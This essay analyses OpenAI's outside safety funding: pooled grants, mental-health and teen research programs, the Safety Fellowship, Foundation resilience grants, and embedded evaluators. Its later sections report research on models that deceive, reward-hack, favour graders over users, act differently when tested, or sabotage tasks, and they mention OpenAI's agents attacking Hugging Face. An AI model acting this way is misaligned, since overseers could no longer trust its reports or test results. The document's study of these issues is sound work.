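The best argument for giving through a pooled fund is that it can support ideas the donor would overlook. Irving argues that safety work inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink and partly because researchers there concentrate on projects that need their special access to advanced models. Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, admits to having underestimated independent research for the same reasons. Company researchers are likely to have the same preferences when they choose outside projects to fund.

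Pooled funds also suit a donor with few grantmaking staff. OpenAI's tiny nonprofit could not have given 101 teams several weeks of help with their proposals. And researchers can apply to many donors with one application.

A pooled fund should also protect grantees from upheaval at any one donor. OpenAI could dissolve another safety team without affecting AISI's agreements. But the administrators have been unstable too. Meridian closed less than two years after the AI Safety Fund began, and AISI lost its chief scientist and part of its alignment team within months of announcing its grants.

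### The case against

The shared funds have a serious disadvantage in being slow. OpenAI planned to get Fast Grants money to recipients about two months after applications closed. AISI took more than five months just to announce its awards, and the AI Safety Fund took about twice as long. The delay is a particular problem for the AI Safety Fund, which pays only for research on models already in use, because a developer may have replaced a model by the time a team is ready to test it.

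The Alignment Project is also less useful to beginners. Its guidance welcomed people new to alignment, but AISI told career changers that they were less likely to win without evidence of successful work in the field. Doctoral students could not lead a project unless their university employed them. The fund has attracted eminent economists and physicists, but the Superalignment Fellowship would have better suited a student looking for a first year in alignment. AISI also pays in arrears, and a small nonprofit may not have the cash to cover salaries until the money arrives. In exceptional cases, AISI can make one payment in advance.

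OpenAI can also offer things that a pooled fund can't supply by itself, such as access to unreleased models and advice from the people who train them. OpenAI acknowledged in February that outsiders often struggle to do research that depends on such access, but its announcement offered The Alignment Project only money. It could give AISI's grantees access as well, on terms that let them publish their findings.

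Pooling still leaves some conflict of interest. AISI tests AI companies' safeguards as well as funding research, so OpenAI now donates to a program run by an organization that tests its safeguards. The problem is less serious because the money goes to outside researchers and not to AISI's own testing, but AISI would still have to find £5.6 million elsewhere to replace OpenAI in a later round. Donors could reduce this pressure by committing money for several years, so that they could not withhold the next payment over an unfavorable test result.

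## Grants for research on mental health and on children, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's earlier grants mostly funded research on future systems or on attackers. Its conflict of interest is more direct when it pays for research on whether its own products harm their users. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued the company. Their son had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and they alleged that the chatbot had helped him plan his death.

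OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Raine should not have used ChatGPT without his parents' consent. But it had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In November, plaintiffs in California filed seven more lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for suicides and delusions, including among adults. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, faced a similar suit over the death of a 14-year-old. Character.AI and Google settled that case in January 2026, but the settlement did not establish that either company was liable.

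### The mental health grants

On 1 December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (OpenAI, 2025) does not mention the lawsuits, so their connection to the grants is an inference from the timing and subject. OpenAI's safety systems group ran the program. OpenAI (2025) specified on the application page that the money came from OpenAI Group PBC, so these grants should not appear in the nonprofit's tax returns.

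Applications were open for 19 days. Applicants had to be adults with a post at a research organization, significant experience with mental health, or both. Companies were a low priority. OpenAI particularly wanted teams that combined technical researchers with mental health experts or with people who had experienced mental illness themselves. It gave nine examples of suitable topics, including:

- how people express distress or delusions in different languages and cultures, and whether AI systems recognize it
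- whether safeguards still work when users write in slang or in less common languages
- what people with experience of mental illness find supportive or harmful in a chatbot
- how therapists and other providers already use AI, and where this creates risks
- how a chatbot should talk to teenagers, or to someone who is grieving
- how AI systems respond to images related to eating disorders

OpenAI suggested that teams produce papers, datasets, guides for scoring a model's answers, and sample conversations. Most of these would help developers improve a chatbot's responses. None of the nine example topics directly addressed how often chatbots make people's mental health worse, although the lawsuits had made that question urgent. Applicants could propose other topics, but each project's budget had to be between $5,000 and $100,000, which would hardly pay for a study that followed thousands of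 users over several years.

Unlike the Superalignment grants, these had no 10% limit on overhead, so universities could charge indirect costs under their usual policies.

OpenAI planned to notify the winners by 15 January 2026. On 28 January it reported that it had done so, after receiving more than 1,000 entries. The $2 million would have paid for 20 grants of the maximum size, enough for fewer than 2% of applicants, or 80 grants averaging $25,000.

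In that update, OpenAI did not disclose the recipients, the number of awards or their total value. The winners had about ten months to work before December 2026, which was long enough to release a dataset or a first paper, but such work is hard to trace without a list of recipients.

### A larger program for research on teenagers

OpenAI wrote in January that it was looking for ways to expand its work on mental health. In September it committed $5 million to research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with grants of up to $1 million each. This time it asked about effects directly. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) invited studies of how different ways of using AI relate to teenagers' development, including their friendships, self-esteem and ability to manage emotions, as well as tests of safeguards and parental support.

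Applicants had to explain who would review the ethics of their study and how they would obtain consent and protect the data. They also needed a plan for what to do if a teenager told them about abuse or was in immediate danger. Up to 10% of each grant could go to overhead.

Applications closed on 6 October, and OpenAI was to notify the winners by 13 November. It required an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings "where appropriate". A team notified in mid-November would have at most four and a half months until the end of that quarter, and might spend much of it getting ethical approval and recruiting teenagers. A survey might produce early findings by March, but a study of how AI affects development would take much longer, because researchers would need to follow the same teenagers as they grew up.

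OpenAI has also supported youth safety work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the region covered by its €500,000 Youth & Wellbeing Grant. On a page about its contributions there, OpenAI quotes Natascha Gerlach of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, who hoped to deepen the center's research into age assurance (ways to establish a user's age).

### The Paris pledge

On 12 November 2026 OpenAI announced another $2 million, this time for a research network it does not run. The network belongs to the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, which launched in Geneva on 7 July, according to UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). France chaired the launch with Spain and Kenya, and the coalition began with 18 states and several UN agencies, according to the French Foreign Ministry's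 *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026). The coalition also includes technology companies, as UN News' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) reports, so it is less independent of the industry than a university or a regulator might be.

OpenAI made the pledge when it signed the coalition's charter at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual meeting on international cooperation. The French presidency published the charter, *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus* (2026), on 10 November. It includes a joint commitment to independent research, an annex on how the research program is organized, and another on evaluation methods and the communication of results. The charter is separate from the *Children First Declaration* (2026), which the Forum launched the same day.

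According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. The grants are for shared measurement tools, which could be valuable because studies are hard to compare if each one defines heavy use or emotional dependence differently. A common questionnaire, for example, would let a team in Kenya check whether a pattern found among French teenagers also appears there.

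OpenAI presented the pledge as a continuation of its *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), in which it called in June for an international institute devoted to young people's safety with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* points out that OpenAI gave no timetable, named no research teams and did not explain how the network would divide the funds. OpenAI also didn't identify who would receive the $2 million on the network's behalf.

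The pledge was about three weeks old at the start of December 2026, too new to have produced results.

### Who controls the findings

The three programs offer researchers quite different protection, at least in their published terms.

| | Mental health grants | Teen development grants | Children's research network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Up to $2 million | $5 million | $2 million from OpenAI |
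| Who chooses projects | OpenAI's panel | OpenAI's panel | Not given in OpenAI's announcement |
| Control of conclusions | No published term | No explicit term, but OpenAI judges proposals partly on independence | Research teams |
| Publication | No published requirement | Encouraged but not required | Promised, including negative or inconclusive results |
| Access to ChatGPT users' data | None offered | None offered | None mentioned in OpenAI's announcement |

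The promise to publish matters even if every published paper is honest and funders never alter one. Suppose 20 teams study whether a chatbot harms teenagers, and eight find that it does. If all 12 of the other studies are published but only four of those eight are, 25% of the published studies will report harm, even though 40% of all the studies found it.

In the teen program, every team must send OpenAI a final report but may choose not to publish anything. A team might hold back a worrying result because it hopes for another grant, or because journals are slow and its money has run out. OpenAI could then know about a danger that parents and regulators don't. Requiring every team to post a short public report, as OpenAI did in its public-input program in 2023, would largely solve this problem and take little work.

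Grantees may also have to sign an agreement with further terms. The teen program's call doesn't specify whether the agreement would let OpenAI review papers before publication. Such a review can be reasonable if it lasts a few weeks and covers only confidential information and users' privacy. A right to delay a paper indefinitely would be a serious problem.

### Paying for evidence about its own product

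Children's advocates already distrust the industry's motives. Euronews' *Profit over safety* (2026) reported an international group's accusation that AI companies fail children. A joint statement published by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation (2026) argues that commercial incentives too often come before children's best interests, and warns that AI systems designed to keep users engaged can exploit children's vulnerabilities.

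The statement is about the industry, but the same concern applies to OpenAI's grants. Families accuse OpenAI of harming their children, and the company is paying for evidence on whether its product does harm. It will also want to use such evidence when it argues about new laws. OpenAI wrote that its teen program may favor projects that can inform policy and regulation in the near or medium term, and it set out its views on youth safety legislation in its announcement of the Paris pledge.

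OpenAI set terms meant to keep the research independent. Applicants to the teen program had to disclose industry funding and other conflicts of interest, and OpenAI promised to judge proposals partly on whether they could produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable to providers of AI products". The Paris terms protect independence better because they apply after the award, when a researcher may have unfavorable findings to report.

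Neither answer addresses how research questions are chosen. OpenAI's criteria for the teen program include independence and how well a project complements the company's internal research. The second criterion is a sensible way to avoid duplication, but it also means the company's priorities influence what outsiders study. OpenAI could fund many excellent studies of how a chatbot should phrase a supportive reply without learning whether some users would be better off not confiding in one at all.

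If researchers refused all industry funding, some of these studies would not take place, and companies would still do their own research in private. It is probably better for researchers to accept the money when a written agreement gives them the right to publish, and for governments and foundations to fund the studies most likely to embarrass the company.

### Data that only OpenAI has

Outside researchers can learn a good deal without OpenAI's help. They can pose as a troubled teenager and record how a chatbot replies, which shows what it can say but not how often it says it. They can survey users, though people may not remember their conversations accurately. They can also ask volunteers to share their chat histories, but someone in a crisis is unlikely to volunteer.

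Serious problems may also be too rare for a study of ordinary size. If one user in 1,000 showed signs of a mental health emergency in a given week, a team that recruited 2,000 people could expect to find two cases. A company with 100 million users would have 100,000, enough to compare age groups, languages and versions of the model.

OpenAI has done research on this scale. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which OpenAI cites in the mental health call, OpenAI staff and MIT researchers used software to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations.

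The company's records could also help separate cause from effect. Teenagers may talk to chatbots more because they are lonely, so a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't prove that chatbots cause it. OpenAI can give a new safeguard to some users before others and compare the two groups. If it picks the groups at random, later differences are probably due to the safeguard. Outsiders can run experiments with volunteers, but they can't change ChatGPT for the public.

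Neither of OpenAI's two calls offers access to such data. Applicants to the teen program had to show that they could reach their study population themselves, although OpenAI may prefer projects that involve ChatGPT. Even with a $1 million grant, outsiders will therefore find it hard to check the company's own statistics about users in distress.

OpenAI has good reasons not to hand over the conversations, which include some of the most private things people write. Removing names may not hide who wrote them. Many users never agreed to take part in research, and some are children. 5Rights complains in its statement that children already have little control over the systems that hold their data, and copying that data to dozens of laboratories would make this worse.

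Researchers could instead write the analysis and have OpenAI run it on its own computers and return only totals for large groups of users. They would publish their plan beforehand so that neither side could later drop an inconvenient comparison. They would still have to trust that OpenAI had used complete data, though an outside auditor with access to the records could check this.

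## The 2026 Safety Fellowship and the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship, which pays people from outside the company to study AI safety for about five months. These researchers, too, work without access to OpenAI's internal systems. When OpenAI announced the fellowship, Zaremba was already building a much larger grant program at the OpenAI Foundation. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations work with some of its unreleased models and internal records.

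### Five months with OpenAI mentors

OpenAI (2026) called the fellowship a pilot and scheduled it to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Researchers, engineers and practitioners from fields including cybersecurity and social science could apply until 3 May. OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by 25 July.

The priority areas were safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable ways to reduce risks, safety methods that protect privacy, oversight of agents, and misuse that could do severe harm. The list, which was not exhaustive, left out interpretability and weak-to-strong generalization, both prominent in OpenAI's 2023 call. Most of the listed areas matter for models people already use, which fits the company's move toward testing current models after it dissolved the Superalignment team.

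Fellows can work remotely or from Berkeley, at Constellation, a research center that also hosts other fellows. By the end they should have produced something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The fellowship was a little more than half over in early December, so no results were due yet.

| | Superalignment Fellowship | Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2023 | April 2026 |
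| Open to | Graduate students | Researchers, engineers and practitioners |
| Length | One year, with hopes of continuing | Just under five months |
| Money | $150,000, half of it a stipend | Monthly stipend, amount not in the announcement |
| Computing | Paid from the other half | Computing support and API credits |
| Contact with OpenAI | Planned Slack workspace and office hours | Close work with OpenAI mentors |

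The earlier fellowship suited a doctoral student who already had a supervisor and a subject but needed money. The new one is better for someone who can leave a job for five months and wants close advice. Five months is a short time for research. A fellow who spends six weeks choosing a question and learning the tools, and four more writing up the results, has about ten weeks left for experiments.

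Mentors also influence what people study. OpenAI staff also mentor newcomers through MATS, a research training program. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* lists 18 OpenAI mentors and says most MATS fellows will work on something that fits a mentor's current research. MATS doesn't present this as part of the Safety Fellowship. But if OpenAI's mentors work the same way in both programs, the Safety Fellowship will train people well but add fewer new ideas than a grant that lets researchers choose their own subject.

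### The timing of the announcement

OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media at 12:12 p.m., hours after The New Yorker published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The reporters had asked to speak with OpenAI researchers who worked on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that could threaten humanity's survival. According to The Next Web, a company representative answered, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing." Farrow drew attention on social media to the timing of the announcement.

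The timing is weak evidence about the fellowship itself, because OpenAI had already set the dates, prepared an application form and arranged workspace at Constellation, which it could hardly have done in a few hours. But it could choose when to announce the fellowship, and it probably knew an article was coming because the reporters had asked for interviews.

A more serious criticism is that the fellowship does nothing to rebuild the safety teams OpenAI had disbanded, most recently in February. Outside fellows can't do everything an internal team does. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* notes that researchers in such programs typically have no direct authority over product releases, and that OpenAI did not detail how it would use their findings in product decisions.

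OpenAI said the program was meant to support independent research and develop new talent. Those are reasonable aims, and Anthropic runs a similar program. As with the earlier fellowship, the best test of whether the new program develops talent will be how many fellows stay in the field.

### Where the Foundation's money comes from

The fellowship is very small compared with what the OpenAI Foundation could spend. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax return.

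The Foundation has to turn some of its OpenAI stake into cash before it can give much away, because a laboratory can't pay salaries with shares in a private company. Its budget also depends on how OpenAI's business does. A 10% fall in the value of the stake would cost the Foundation $16.7 billion, two thirds of the $25 billion it promised in October 2025 for health and AI resilience together.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted in December that the Foundation had set no timetable for spending the $25 billion. In March 2026 the Foundation added a target of spending at least $1 billion across all its programs within a year. In June it repeated both figures but still gave no deadline for the $25 billion, describing it only as money for "the years ahead".

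凤凰网 reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over about eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars by early December. If "invest" in the March promise meant approving grants, the Foundation met its nearer target about four months early, but if it meant paying them, the Foundation was still short of the target.

### What counts as resilience

Zaremba left OpenAI's frontier research in March 2026 to run the resilience program, according to the technology newsletter Sources. He was using a memoir by the epidemiologist William Foege, about the campaign that eradicated smallpox, as a guide.

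In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba compares AI with electricity. Early electric power caused fires and killed people, and some cities considered giving it up. It became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, electrical codes and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. Zaremba argues that AI will need similar protections, but that society has years instead of decades to build them.

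The argument also marks a change in OpenAI's thinking. Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team expected a good outcome to depend mainly on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now as one part of a larger problem. The program began with four areas:

- Biosecurity includes making dangerous materials harder to get, spotting outbreaks early, and improving protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.
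- Cybersecurity money is mainly for important organizations that can't afford to defend themselves against attackers who use AI.
- Model safety covers independent evaluation, public infrastructure for checking that models are safe in use, and alignment research.
- Work on young people begins with independent research into how AI affects their learning, relationships and development.

The Foundation treats AI's effect on jobs as part of resilience too, but has a separate program for it.

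In June, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants and would announce them soon. He did not say how much each of the four areas would receive. An equal split would give model safety about $32 million, more than three times the total for the Superalignment program, and even a tenth of the money would be $13 million. But model safety also includes evaluation and infrastructure, so alignment researchers might receive only a small part of either sum.

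At the start of October, the OpenAI Foundation still presented Zaremba's June post as its latest news on resilience. A month earlier, it had added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, to its board. His appointment makes it more likely that someone there will argue for alignment grants, but it doesn't show that the Foundation has made any.

### A grant to detect new diseases

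SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, has announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to detect outbreaks faster, including those caused by engineered pathogens.

Many disease tests look for particular known germs, so they may miss a new one. SecureBio instead uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without looking for any particular germ. It collects wastewater and nasal swabs, then uses software to look for suspicious sequences. The process takes about two weeks. With the grant, SecureBio plans to reduce this to three days within a year, mostly by improving transport, laboratory work and data processing. It also plans to collect nasal swabs in three more cities and pay outside experts to look for ways to evade the system.

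If an infection doubled every three days, there would be nearly 13 times as many cases after 14 days as after three. Health officials would still have to act on a warning on day three, but the outbreak would be much smaller.

SecureBio has a possible conflict of interest because it also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. It keeps that work in a separate team with its own leadership and budget. The grant can pay only for disease detection and doesn't restrict what anyone at SecureBio may publish. These arrangements protect the evaluators from direct pressure, but SecureBio still has an incentive to keep its donor happy, especially since it expects that a system able to protect a whole country would need far more money.

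### Keeping the sums apart

The resilience grants are easy to confuse with other money from the Foundation or OpenAI. For example, OpenAI's September pledge of $1 billion for cyber defense is separate from the Foundation's promise to invest $1 billion across its programs.

Biosecurity research also has several sources of funding. The UK government is putting £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the two companies will add up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash. In August OpenAI also gave $1 million to 14 projects on AI's economic and social effects, according to Chalfant (2026) in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. One recipient, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is working to improve monitoring for people who misuse AI to make biological weapons. Scientific American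 could not establish how much of the $1 million the initiative received.

The Foundation announced its first $100 million of life science grants in April. In September it added more than $125 million for public datasets, which *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes as a second science program.

| Recipient or program | Who gives | Announced sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
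| The Alignment Project | OpenAI | $7.5 million | Alignment research |
| First resilience grants | Foundation | More than $130 million | Several areas, including model safety |
| SecureBio | Foundation | $17.2 million, possibly part of the $130 million | Biosecurity |
| UK biosecurity laboratory | OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million in credits and access | Biosecurity |
| Daybreak pledge | OpenAI | $1 billion, including subsidized access | Cyber defense |
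| Life science grants | Foundation | More than $225 million | Health |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | Foundation | $50 million | Community groups |

The Foundation's amounts in the table add up to a little over $400 million, less than half of the $1 billion it has approved. The rest may include further resilience grants, but the Foundation also has programs on jobs, farming and voice technology, so the $1 billion total is a poor measure of its spending on AI safety.

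### Four outside teams at OpenAI

Some research needs resources that the OpenAI Foundation doesn't own. A grantee who wants to study an unreleased OpenAI model, for example, needs the company's permission, however large the grant. In a job advertisement, the Foundation describes plans to supply grantees with AI resources by getting model access from OpenAI and perhaps buying or renting computing power elsewhere.

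OpenAI already used outside testers. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes such tests as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. A June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows the usual terms. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, could use OpenAI's API to query the final version and a "railfree" version and to read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered some of METR's questions. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

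On 16 November OpenAI announced deeper access for METR and three other organizations. OpenAI calls their staff embedded assessors, and they are studying different parts of its safety work:

- Apollo Research is checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI, looking at training, evaluations and the company's own use of its models.
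- METR is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It chooses its own priorities within the access it has.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks. As Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains, it wants to know how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.
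- Goodfire is analyzing what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. Unlike a contractor, who helps a company improve its models, an independent assessor also helps the public judge them.

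Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. If evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions. These terms are better for independent research than those METR had in June.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, for instance from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo can't verify it, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the employee said.

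### "Employee-like access"

On 12 September, after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had already pledged a similar program.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the terms in November were narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors could examine only very limited areas and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

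Von Arx argued that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. An assessor may have all the test results and still not know that the researchers who ran the tests distrust those results. Employees can tell the assessor this, but they may be less willing to if the company knows about the conversation.

Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees. The three later said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. Korbak knew the work at first hand, though he may have a grievance over his firing. MATS lists him among its OpenAI mentors, so newcomers may have lost a mentor when he left.

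OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak with more employees and can use a formal process to get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

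OpenAI has good reasons to be careful. Slack contains trade secrets and private matters, and every additional person with access to an unreleased model is a security risk. The lack of standards also justifies starting with a pilot. But all of this was equally true in September, so it doesn't explain why Altman promised more. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise. This makes a retreat look more likely, although a four-month pilot could still lead to broader access.

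### Why access can matter more than money

A researcher who is turned down for an OpenAI grant can ask a foundation or a government for the same amount, but only OpenAI can offer access to its unreleased models, training records and internal discussions.

To track whether a model's behavior gets worse during training, researchers need copies that the developer saved along the way. The public normally gets only the finished model, and two models can give the same answers after very different training. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research helped show that models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning goes on, a trend that researchers could not have followed with only the finished model.

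More money helps researchers detect rare behavior, up to a point. If an agent sabotages its task once in every 10,000 runs, a team that tests it 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing sabotage at least once, while a team that can afford 30,000 runs has a 95% chance. But Apollo and OpenAI have found that models may act differently when they recognize a test. If this agent behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it, even a million artificial tests might find nothing. OpenAI's records of how its own staff use the agent would be more informative, because those tasks are real.

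Access also leaves researchers more dependent on the company than a cash grant does. Once a university has the money, it can usually finish the project even if the donor dislikes the early results, but an assessor needs OpenAI's cooperation until the work is done, and perhaps again for the next model. This gives assessors a reason to be tactful even if OpenAI never asks them to be. OpenAI could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access to several models in advance and agreeing to end it only for a serious breach of confidentiality or security.

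Many projects need none of this. Li and Arora could prove theorems without seeing GPT-4's training data, Wagner's lab tested its defenses on open models, and SecureBio collects its own samples. A lack of money is more likely to hold these projects back. Safety fellows can design a monitor for AI agents and use API credits to test it on OpenAI's public models, but they can't check for themselves whether it would have caught the problems in the company's internal records.

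Researchers with excellent access still need funding. Employing six people for four months costs two years' salary, plus computing costs. A small nonprofit without other funding might have to turn down an offer of access or let the company it is examining pay its staff.
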